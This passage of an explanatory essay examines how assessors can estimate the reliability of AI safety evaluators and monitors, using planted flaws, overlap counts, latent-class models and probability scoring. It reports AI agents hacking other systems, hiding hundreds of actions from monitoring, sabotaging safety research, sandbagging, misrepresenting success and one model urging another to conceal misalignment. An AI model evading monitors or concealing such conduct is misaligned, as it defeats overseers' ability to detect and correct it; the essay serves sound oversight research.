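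Planted threats may also make people better at searching. Becker and colleagues had students look for rare letters on a screen and added extra trials that always contained a target. This raised the share of rare targets the students found in the other trials without causing noticeably more false alarms. But when students had to look for two different letters and the extra trials contained only one of them, they did not get better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often. AI evaluators who often encounter planted deception might likewise look harder only for deception, so the assessor should vary the kinds of flaw.

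Other studies found smaller benefits or more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts an earlier study of seven possible remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and they also caused more false alarms. In an experiment by Kunar and colleagues, volunteers who were falsely told they were missing about 40% of cancers missed fewer of them but flagged more healthy scans, and became no better at telling scans with cancer from healthy ones.

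Someone also has to check the tests themselves. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through checkpoints. GAO, the government's audit office, found problems with how TSA ran these tests. Its *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified report from January 2019, omits the test results. Defense Daily reported that one TSA office chose its tests according to risk assessments and got good-quality results, while another relied on professional judgment and could not ensure the quality of its results.

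### Do planted results predict natural ones?

Even a careful test with planted flaws measures only how well evaluators find planted flaws, and natural ones could be harder or easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small part of a model in ways researchers can detect, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues see reasons for error in both directions. The hidden abilities of a password-locked model may be easier to bring out than those of a model with its own reasons to sandbag. But a model that reasons openly about sandbagging might reveal its plan, which their models could not do.

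Planted flaws are also limited to the kinds someone has thought of, so few tests designed before the summer of 2026 would have covered anything like the attack on Hugging Face.

An evaluator can raise its score by training for the test. Both research teams released their models, so other people can check and build on the work, but evaluators can also practise on the models. An AI evaluator might have read about the planted behaviours during its training. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so a stricter comparison would leave those out. An assessor can keep the test useful by planting new flaws each time and keeping some kinds of flaw secret.

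Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image*, proposed checking whether results from planted threats transfer to real threats by comparing how well airport screeners detected real and fictional threat images. Yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a later thesis, still describes the reliability and validity of data from projected threats as "poorly researched and not confirmed". Airports use such tests routinely and have far more data than AI assessors do, but routine use doesn't prove that a test predicts real performance.

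A similar comparison for AI would use old versions of models that turned out to have natural flaws. The assessor would mix these with sound models and models with planted flaws of the same kinds, and give them to evaluators without saying what was wrong. The natural flaws could not be well known, because any evaluator asked to examine Mythos 5, for example, would now know to look for reckless hacking. Developers could supply less familiar cases from the flaws they found and fixed before release.

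Ten natural flaws would be enough for a rough check. If an evaluator caught 27 of 30 planted flaws and natural ones were no harder to catch, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least seven of the ten. It would have a 1.3% chance of catching five or fewer, so a result that low would strongly suggest that the test with planted flaws had overstated its skill.

With several evaluators, the assessor could also see whether those that did best on planted flaws did best on natural ones. If so, planted tests would be a good way to choose between evaluators, even if everyone's detection rate was lower in real work. Estimating residual risk is harder, because the detection rates for planted and natural flaws must match or differ by a known amount.

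Neither AuditBench nor the sandbagging exercise made this comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best represents the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. Even a successful comparison would leave some doubt, because it could include only natural flaws that somebody had found, and the flaws that every evaluator has missed may be harder to find.

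## Use lesser failures, second examinations and stated probabilities

Planted flaws are artificial, so an assessor will also want evidence about natural ones. The assessor can get it without waiting for a catastrophe by counting smaller failures, having a second evaluator examine the same system, or asking the evaluator to put probabilities on its verdicts.

### Near misses

Small failures are more common than severe ones, so a record of them grows faster. Suppose 2% of systems have a severe flaw, such as a willingness to break into other companies' computers, and 20% have a milder one, such as ignoring an instruction to stay inside one folder. An evaluator who examines 40 systems will encounter, on average, 0.8 with the severe flaw and eight with the milder one.

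Success with mild flaws is evidence about severe ones only if the two have the same causes. Suppose an evaluator catches 27 of 30 mild flaws, which gives an estimated detection rate of 87.5%. The assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that severe flaws have the same causes and are as easy to find. Otherwise, the assessor has no idea of the detection rate and uses 50%. The estimate for severe flaws is then

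0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%.

Even a perfect score on thousands of mild flaws couldn't raise this above 80%, because the doubt about causes would remain.

To reduce that doubt, the assessor can ask what would have turned a small failure into a severe one. If the answer is a single permission or a wrong setting, the two failures probably share a cause. This seems to have been true of Anthropic's milder cases of reckless behaviour, since Mythos 5 later behaved similarly with real targets.

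During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. An assessor can count each of these lesser failures as a miss by the earlier evaluations if OpenAI claimed those evaluations covered it. The assessor should credit the new evaluations only for catching behaviours other than those they were built from.

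A drop in near misses is harder to interpret. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents to METR in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. If visible misbehaviour falls from ten runs in 1,000 to two, the models may have improved, or they may still misbehave in ten runs and hide it in eight.

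### Partial successes on dangerous tasks

Evaluators also look for partial successes when they test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. They divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position before each one, and count how often it reaches that milestone.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what an evaluator can conclude if the agent never succeeds. They used results from a 2024 study by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten unguided attempts at each of a task's four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

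The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An attempt is one try at one milestone.

Both numbers are based on the highest success rate still compatible with 40 failures. If the agent succeeds with probability p at each milestone, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 2.5% when p is about 8.8%.

- If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. The chance of that from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. There are 166 places in 169 attempts where such a run could begin, so the total chance is at most 166 in 16,600, or 1%.
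- If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes. The chance of at least four is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

So a reader who is told of "no successes in 40 attempts" most needs to know how many attempts the verdict covers and what the agent can carry over from one attempt to the next. A competent evaluator would report both. Agents that can save files or leave messages for one another, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, may be closer to the case that allows only ten.

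Both answers assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared positions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the milestone tests don't check it. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the true rate of success on whole tasks.

Successes at different milestones may also share a cause. Suppose a certain tool is left unsecured in 8.8% of real uses, and an agent succeeds at every milestone in those uses and fails at every milestone in the rest. Separate tests of the milestones would each show a success rate of about 8.8%, but the agent would complete the whole task in 8.8% of uses, not 1 in 16,600.

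### When new kinds of failure stop appearing

An evaluator can also use ordinary failures to decide when to stop testing. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If an evaluator runs 1,000 tasks and sees 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, the chance that the next task produces a new kind is about 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%.

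*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that an evaluator can check after every run. An ordinary confidence limit is valid for a number of runs fixed in advance, so an evaluator that keeps checking it and stops as soon as it looks good enough will be wrong too often. The new limit remains valid under repeated checking. On records of real coding agents, it was also lower, and so more useful, than limits based on the older estimate.

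The method requires test tasks that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and someone who can recognise a failure and decide whether it is new. It also treats all new kinds of failure alike. With a limit of 0.5%, 10,000 sessions could produce as many as 50 new kinds of failure on average, and one of them could be catastrophic.

The limit is useful for judging the evaluator because it is a prediction people can check within weeks. If users meet 200 new kinds of failure in the first 10,000 sessions, the evaluator stopped too early or tested the wrong tasks.

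### Counting what two evaluators both found

Suppose one evaluator finds 12 flaws in a system, a second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first evaluator caught 8 of the second's 10 flaws, so its detection rate is about 80%. If its 12 flaws are 80% of the total, there are

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

flaws in all. The two evaluators found 14 different ones between them, which leaves one that both missed.

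This method comes from counting animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. They also show that the simple formula can be misleading when the numbers are small. Their own formula for two people who each search for everything gives

(12 − 8 + 1) × (10 − 8 + 1) / 8 ≈ 1.9

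missed flaws, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The 80% is just as uncertain, since it comes from only ten flaws. If every detection rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the true one is between 48% and 94%.

The assessor needs to count the flaws that only the first evaluator found, those only the second found, and those both found. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), totals across many items are enough. Someone also has to confirm that the flaws are real. If the two that only the second evaluator reported were false alarms, the first evaluator would have caught 8 out of 8, for an estimated detection rate of 100%.

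A bigger problem is that the formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find, but the system may have flaws that neither evaluator's methods can detect.

| Flaws neither evaluator can detect | Total flaws | First evaluator's true detection rate | Estimate from the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| 15 | 30 | 40% | 80% |

The two lists are the same in every row, so the assessor can't tell from them which row is right. Flaws that are merely hard to find cause a smaller error in the same direction. Two evaluators that each miss 10% of flaws, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, would each appear to miss only 6%.

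Software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They ran into the same problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the estimates come out too low, and they propose correcting them with a factor based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that, with fewer than four inspectors, the method substantially underestimated the remaining faults and no version of it was accurate enough.

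Few AI systems get four separate examinations, so an assessor should usually treat 15 as a minimum and 80% as a maximum. This doesn't apply if the evaluators divided the work between them, because they would then find few of the same flaws even if both were excellent, and the formula would underrate them.

An overlap estimate is more trustworthy if the second evaluator chose its own methods and hadn't seen the first evaluator's list. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, separates assessments that check the developer's own tests from those that use different methods. An evaluator that repeats the developer's tests may find mistakes in how the developer ran them, but it will miss whatever those tests can't detect.

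### A second look at OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research did a second examination at OpenAI in 2026, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review lasted from 21 July to 11 August, and the researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. On 22 October, the two organisations reported finding several new vulnerabilities.

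OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the problems that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes. Their findings cover the system only as it stood up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. The findings therefore don't establish whether the expanded system is safe, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a verdict on that.

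The review is good evidence that OpenAI's own checks had missed something. The public can't calculate those checks' detection rate from it without knowing how many vulnerabilities OpenAI had already found and how many of those the reviewers also found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The reviewers could not disclose the redactions on their own, although they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

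Publishing the three counts would allow a rough estimate without describing any vulnerability. A later team could also test the patches and report only how many worked.

### Estimating error rates without the answers

An overlap estimate needs confirmed flaws. When nobody can confirm them, statisticians can still learn something about evaluators' error rates from how often the evaluators agree. Latent-class methods treat the true state of each system as unknown, or latent, and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

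In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published such a method for two medical tests used on two populations. Let d₁ and d₂ be two evaluators' detection rates, f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates, and π the base rate in one group of systems. The probability that both evaluators flag a system is

d₁d₂π + f₁f₂(1 − π).

The first part of the equation covers flawed systems and the second covers sound ones. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses the same equation for cattle, and similar equations for the other combinations of results.

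One group of systems provides only three independent pieces of data, which isn't enough to find all five unknowns. A second group provides three more pieces and adds only one unknown, its own base rate, so a solution is possible.

It assumes that the groups have different base rates, that each evaluator has the same error rates in both groups, and that the evaluators' errors are independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that errors are independent if, once we know whether an animal is infected, learning one test's result doesn't change what we expect from the other.

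Similar tests often violate the assumption of conditional independence. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did not assume that two tests measuring the same biological process were independent of each other, but did assume that they were independent of other kinds of test. Two AI evaluators that both question a model and read its answers are similar in the same way. An evaluator that examines the model's internal activity may be more independent of them. Ignoring the dependence between tests can bias the estimates of their accuracy, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*.

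The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful for AI. Chatbots and agents may have different base rates of failure, but an evaluator who is good at examining chatbots may be poor at examining agents.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a related method in 1979 that works with many observers. It uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* lists among the standard tools for medical tests without a gold standard. Applied to safety verdicts, it has four steps:

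1. Guess which systems are flawed, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each evaluator's detection and false-alarm rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each system is flawed, so that more accurate evaluators count for more.
4. Repeat steps two and three until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that at step three the base rate is 2%, and each of three evaluators detects 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound systems. A system is then 99% likely to be flawed if all three flag it but 52% likely if exactly two do, a difference that a majority vote would ignore.

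If all the evaluators share a blind spot, they will all pass the systems affected by it. The algorithm will then classify those systems as sound and overestimate everyone's detection rate. It also cannot estimate detection rates if nobody flags anything. It is better suited to thousands of transcripts that several people or models have judged than to 40 verdicts on whole systems.

### Scoring stated probabilities

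An evaluator can also state how likely it thinks a failure is. The logarithmic score for this forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

| Forecast of a failure | Score if no failure occurs | Score if a failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 |

This score rewards honesty. An evaluator that believes the risk is 1% has an expected score of −0.056 if it reports that figure and −0.070 if it reports 0.1%. One that reports zero risk scores minus infinity if the failure happens.

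The gap between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so a gap of 2.30 means that the record favours one by a factor of ten. If the true rate is 1%, the forecaster who says 1% gains on the one who says 0.1% by an average of

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

per verdict. Reaching 2.30 therefore takes about 164 verdicts on average.

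With fewer verdicts, the wrong forecaster will often be ahead, because a record without a failure favours the lower forecast. Even after 164 verdicts, there is a 19% chance that no failure has happened, in which case the wrong forecaster is still ahead.

### Ask about commoner events

The assessor can learn much faster by also asking for forecasts of more frequent events. The table shows the average number of verdicts needed to favour a correct forecaster by a factor of ten over one whose forecasts are too low.

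| True rate | Other forecast is a tenth of the true rate | Other forecast is half the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 164 | 1,184 |
| 10% | 16 | 111 |
| 30% | 5 | 32 |

These questions should still concern the evaluator's work. How likely is a second evaluator to find a serious flaw in this system within three months? Will users find a way around the safeguards in the first week? When Apollo reports whether OpenAI's models attempted subversion during internal use, it could add the probability that another team, given the same logs, would find an attempt.

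Good calibration on such questions doesn't show that an evaluator can find flaws. If 2% of systems are flawed, an evaluator that tests nothing and always says "2%" is perfectly calibrated. A second evaluator might detect 80% of flaws, wrongly flag 5% of sound systems, and assign a 25% risk to systems it flags and 0.4% to those it passes. It is also calibrated, but it gets a better logarithmic score because it separates risky systems from safe ones. If someone established the truth about every system, the results would favour the second evaluator by a factor of ten after about 64 systems on average.

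Calibration on common events also doesn't guarantee calibration on rare ones. An evaluator may accurately estimate the chances of events with a 30% or 10% probability because it sees many of them and learns from its mistakes. It gets almost no such practice with 0.1% risks, which may also have different causes.

Hidden failures distort the scores as well. If the true failure rate is 1% but only half of failures are discovered, an evaluator that predicts 0.5% will tend to score better than one that correctly predicts 1%. The assessor should therefore choose questions that somebody will definitely answer, and decide in advance who will answer them.

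## Decide how far to rely on the next verdict

Suppose an evaluator has just passed a system and a board has to decide whether to release it. The evaluator caught 27 of 30 planted flaws in a blind test, so its estimated detection rate is 87.5%. Assume a false-alarm rate of 5% and a base rate of 2%. The base rate is uncertain, but 2% is plausible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. However, a rate per session isn't a rate per system.

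If the evaluator examined 10,000 such systems, its verdicts would on average divide like this:

| | Flag | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 175 | 25 | 200 |
| Not flawed | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

The risk after a pass is 25 in 9,335, or about 0.27%, compared with 2% before the examination. A flag is correct in 175 of 665 cases, or about 26% of the time.

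These figures assume that the evaluator catches real flaws as often as planted ones, which nobody has checked. If it catches them half as often, a pass lowers the risk only from 2% to about 1.2%, and a flag is right about 15% of the time. A pass from an evaluator that passes everything leaves the risk at 2%.

### Which number to measure next

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The ranges for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are those compatible with 27 catches out of 30 and two false alarms on 30 sound systems.

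| Assumption | Values tried | Risk after a pass | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% to 10% | 0.01% to 1.4% | 2% to 66% |
| Real flaws caught, compared with planted ones | Half as often to equally often | 1.2% to 0.27% | 15% to 26% |
| Detection rate on planted flaws | 74% to 96% | 0.56% to 0.09% | 23% to 28% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% to 21% | 0.26% to 0.32% | 47% to 8% |

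The base rate affects both answers most, so an assessor who has no idea what it is should estimate it first. If a search of past logs and confirmed flags narrows it to between 1% and 4%, the risk after a pass is between 0.13% and 0.55%. The biggest remaining doubt is whether the evaluator's success with planted flaws carries over to real ones. For judging the evaluator, that doubt matters more than the base rate. Whatever the base rate, a pass divides the odds of a flaw by 7.6 if the planted results carry over fully, but by only 1.7 if the evaluator catches real flaws half as often.

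The assessor can reduce the doubt by testing the evaluator on old models whose natural flaws the developer found and fixed. Suppose the board considers full and half carry-over equally likely. The risk after a pass is then about 0.73%. If the evaluator catches eight of ten natural flaws, the odds become about 13 to 1 in favour of full carry-over, and the risk falls to 0.34%. If it catches only four, the risk rises to about 1.2%.

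The false-alarm rate hardly affects what a pass means. But a team that has to investigate flags should measure that rate early, because it largely determines how much of its work will be wasted.

### How low the risk has to be

A residual risk of 0.27% may be acceptable for one system and reckless for another. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give a rule for deciding when to accept AI-written documents after checking only some of their claims, and it works for safety verdicts too. Let V be the gain from accepting something sound and L the loss from accepting something flawed. Accept only if the probability that it is sound is at least

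L / (V + L).

Suppose that releasing a sound system now, instead of in a month, is worth $5 million, and that releasing a flawed one would cost $1 billion. The board can then tolerate a residual risk of about 0.5%, so it should release the system if the risk is 0.27% and wait if it is 1.2%. It should also wait at 0.73%, but the test on ten natural flaws is worth paying for because a good result would change that decision.

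If the loss were $10 billion, the limit would be 0.05%. With a 2% base rate, the evaluator would need a detection rate of about 97.7% to get the risk that low. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require catching nearly 130 planted flaws without a miss. So for the worst harms, no realistic test of one evaluator can justify a release by itself.

The developer usually receives most of V, while other people may bear most of L. A regulator should therefore put the whole loss into the formula, and a board that counts only the company's share will release too early.

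### Acting on a flag that is probably wrong

With the same costs, investigating a flag for a month is worthwhile even though about three in four flags are wrong. Ignoring the flag saves $5 million but leaves a 26% chance of losing $1 billion, an expected loss of about $260 million. Even at a base rate of 0.1%, where fewer than 2% of flags are right, the expected loss is about $17 million.

This assumes that the investigation would find any real flaw and that the developer could fix it. If investigators found only half of the real flaws, waiting would have half the benefit but would still be the better choice in both cases.

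The argument is harder to apply when an evaluator reads thousands of transcripts, because reviewing one flag takes time away from reviewing others. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from monitoring its internal coding agents. Suppose a team with that capacity receives flags from a monitor that reads 10,000 transcripts a week, ten of which contain misconduct. With an 87.5% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises about 508 flags, nine of them correct. A team that reads thirty at random will find a real case about every other week.

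### False alarms in real use

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, ran into this problem with the AI judges that look for rare failures in its products, such as mishandling a pupil in crisis. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second model re-examined 140,000 failures the judges had recorded over six months and did not corroborate 94% of them. In a separate comparison, the team established that only 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were right.

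The team then chose the most suitable model for each of 21 kinds of failure and rewrote most of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. For 16 of the 21, the judge also had to fail the same output three to five times in a row before flagging it. The new judges raised 88 flags, and 43 of them (49%) were right. They found more real failures than before with about a fiftieth of the flags.

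To check that the judges hadn't become too lenient, the team tested them on 570 invented failures, and the judges caught every one. The team had designed every case to be unambiguous, so this result is reassuring only about flagrant failures. The smallest set had 12 cases, so the detection rate for that kind of failure could be as low as 73.5%. Requiring unanimity is also likely to miss subtle failures. If a judge has a 70% chance of detecting a subtle failure in a single run, and the runs are independent, it will detect that failure in all five runs only 17% of the time.

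In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on agent logs that METR's reviewers had labelled for misconduct. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, though most of the sandbagging came from models instructed to sandbag. Hall and Thompson concluded that such auditors are not yet suitable where catching nearly every case is important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

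The second conclusion is doubtful when misconduct is rare. To estimate the base rate of misconduct, an assessor subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of logs flagged, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If an auditor has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and flags 6.5% of logs, the estimated base rate is 2%. If the false-alarm rate is really 6%, the estimate falls to 0.7%. The assessor would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, or check a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

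Detection is much harder when someone is trying to deceive the auditor. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions. In 104 audits, people with AI assistance spent up to 90 minutes deciding whether a version was sabotaged. Overall, they did not do significantly better than chance. When a stated suspicion of 54% or more counted as a flag, they caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised those figures to 82% and 73%.

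All the sabotage came from one person who already knew the honest results, so another saboteur might be easier or harder to catch. The auditors also expected half of the work to be sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of the work were sabotaged and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of flags would be right.

Flags are far more reliable when flaws are common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for agents that reach the right answer without doing the work. Two of the models did this on roughly one run in eight, and another did it on half. The researchers checked all 63 flags for two models by hand, and every one was right. They also planted answers of this kind in runs that the detector had cleared. It caught 36 of 38, and it wrongly flagged 2 of 45 comparable runs in which the agent had done the work.

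Here is what these error rates would mean if 2% of cases were flawed:

| Evaluator | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Risk after a pass | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 95% | 4% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Best AI auditors on sandbagging (Hall and Thompson) | 80% | 5% | 0.4% | 25% |
| People looking for sabotage, higher threshold (Shenoy and colleagues) | 51% | 31% | 1.4% | 3% |
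| People looking for sabotage, lower threshold (Shenoy and colleagues) | 82% | 73% | 1.3% | 2% |

In the last two rows, the auditors catch far more sabotage at the lower threshold, but they also fail much more of the honest work, so a pass is almost the same evidence of honesty as at the higher threshold.

### What a partial check is worth

An evaluator may reach its verdict after checking only part of the evidence. Suppose a developer's safety report makes 40 claims, two of them false, and the evaluator checks five at random. The first false claim has a 35 in 40 chance of being among the unchecked ones. If it is, the second has a 34 in 39 chance of being there too. The evaluator therefore misses both with probability

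(35/40) × (34/39) ≈ 76%.

If 2% of such reports contain two false claims and the rest contain none, a pass lowers the risk that a report contains false claims only from 2% to about 1.5%. This assumes that the evaluator recognises every false claim it checks. If it recognises 87.5% of them, the chance of missing both rises only from 76% to 79%, so checking more claims would help far more than checking the same five better. A perfect checker would have to examine 31 of the 40 claims to bring the chance of missing both below 5%.

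Adding true claims to a document makes a pass easier to get and less informative. Suppose that half of all documents are reliable and the rest contain two false claims each. Bańka and Chudziak calculate that a reader who wants to be 80% sure of a document after a pass needs someone to check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. They confirmed the effect on sets of factual claims from two public collections, but they used the known answers as a perfect checker, so they didn't test how well real reviewers do. A developer could weaken an audit without lying if it padded its safety report with claims nobody disputes.

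Evaluators can improve their chances of finding false claims by choosing what to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing how well people understand AI-led research. Auditors could choose what to check at random, by warning signs, or both, and the paper describes warning signs as important for early detection when failures are rare. If warning signs narrowed the 40 claims to ten that included both false ones, checking five of those ten would miss both only 22% of the time. But if the ten included neither false claim, an evaluator who checked only those would miss both, so some checks should stay random.

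Even checking every item may not be enough if the evaluator looks at them one at a time. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures become visible only when an auditor analyses several transcripts together. For example, an agent might contribute one harmless-looking step to a larger attack.

### Five ways to respond to a pass

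A regulator, board or insurer can accept the pass if the residual risk stays below its limit under every assumption it considers plausible. An insurer can also charge for the uncertainty. For a possible loss of $1 billion, the expected cost is $2.7 million if the risk is 0.27%, $12 million if it is 1.2% and $20 million if the pass is worthless. But if an insurer relies on one evaluator for many clients, a blind spot in that evaluator's work would affect all of them at once.

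If the risk is too high, the decision-maker can accept a narrower claim. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring found, among other problems, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Since the reviewers had not verified OpenAI's fixes, a regulator could accept that outsiders had examined the system as it was on 21 July, but not that the current system works. A board could also restrict how the system is used. If cutting off its internet access reduced the worst loss from $1 billion to $100 million, the tolerable risk would rise from 0.5% to almost 5%, and the doubtful pass would be good enough.

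Another option is to add a different kind of evaluator. In the sabotage study, human and AI auditors found different problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that none of the people had even partly identified. The second evaluator should work from the original evidence, not the first one's report, because an AI auditor that reads other agents' reports mostly repeats them. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found that such an auditor blamed someone in 62.6% of sound cases after a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect.

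The decision-maker can commission a test on planted flaws, with some natural ones if possible, when the result could change the decision. Regulators have a further reason to do so, because they could withdraw an auditor's licence over poor test results without waiting for a disaster. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, criticises proposals to license private auditors and withdraw the licence of any that fail to ensure the government's standards. He argues that such penalties come too late to affect behaviour, as with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Basing penalties on test results would not answer his other objection, that competing auditors will put speed and cost ahead of safety, unless regulators also stopped developers from choosing their own auditors.

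Finally, the decision-maker can refuse to treat the pass as evidence. This is reasonable if nobody has tested the evaluator, it has never raised a flag, and the developer chose what it saw. Refusing leaves the estimated risk at the base rate without implying that the system is dangerous, and the developer has to lower that risk some other way.

### A form for reporting the record

An evaluator's record is easy to overstate even when every number in it is true. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test of its own audits, a person working with an AI agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. "A 100% detection rate with no false alarms" would be accurate, but three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 40%. That summary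 would also omit that the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, which the paper's title makes clear.

The form below, filled in for an invented evaluator, gives counts rather than percentages alone. It separates verdicts that people checked from those where no problem has been reported. It also records the evaluator's version, because a change of model can suddenly change an AI evaluator's verdicts. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one AI judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day.

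| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator and version | Team of six with an AI assistant, methods unchanged since March 2026 |
| What the verdicts cover | Unauthorised access to outside systems, within six months of release |
| Verdicts | 40 systems from 8 model families, including unpublished verdicts |
| Flags | 3: one confirmed, one false alarm, one unresolved |
| Passes | 37, with no known failure. Outsiders checked 9 at random and found none |
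| Planted flaws | Caught 27 of 30 (74% to 96%), planted by two methods |
| Sound systems in the same test | Wrongly flagged 2 of 30 (2% to 21%) |
| Natural flaws | Not tested |
| Share of the evidence examined | 5 of the developer's 40 safety claims, chosen at random |
| Selection and payment | The developer chose and paid the evaluator and could redact the report |
| Risk after a full examination and a pass, if 2% of systems are flawed | 0.27% if real flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones, 1.2% if the evaluator catches them half as often |
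| Risk if the evaluator checks only 5 of 40 claims | About 1.5%, if flawed reports contain two false claims |
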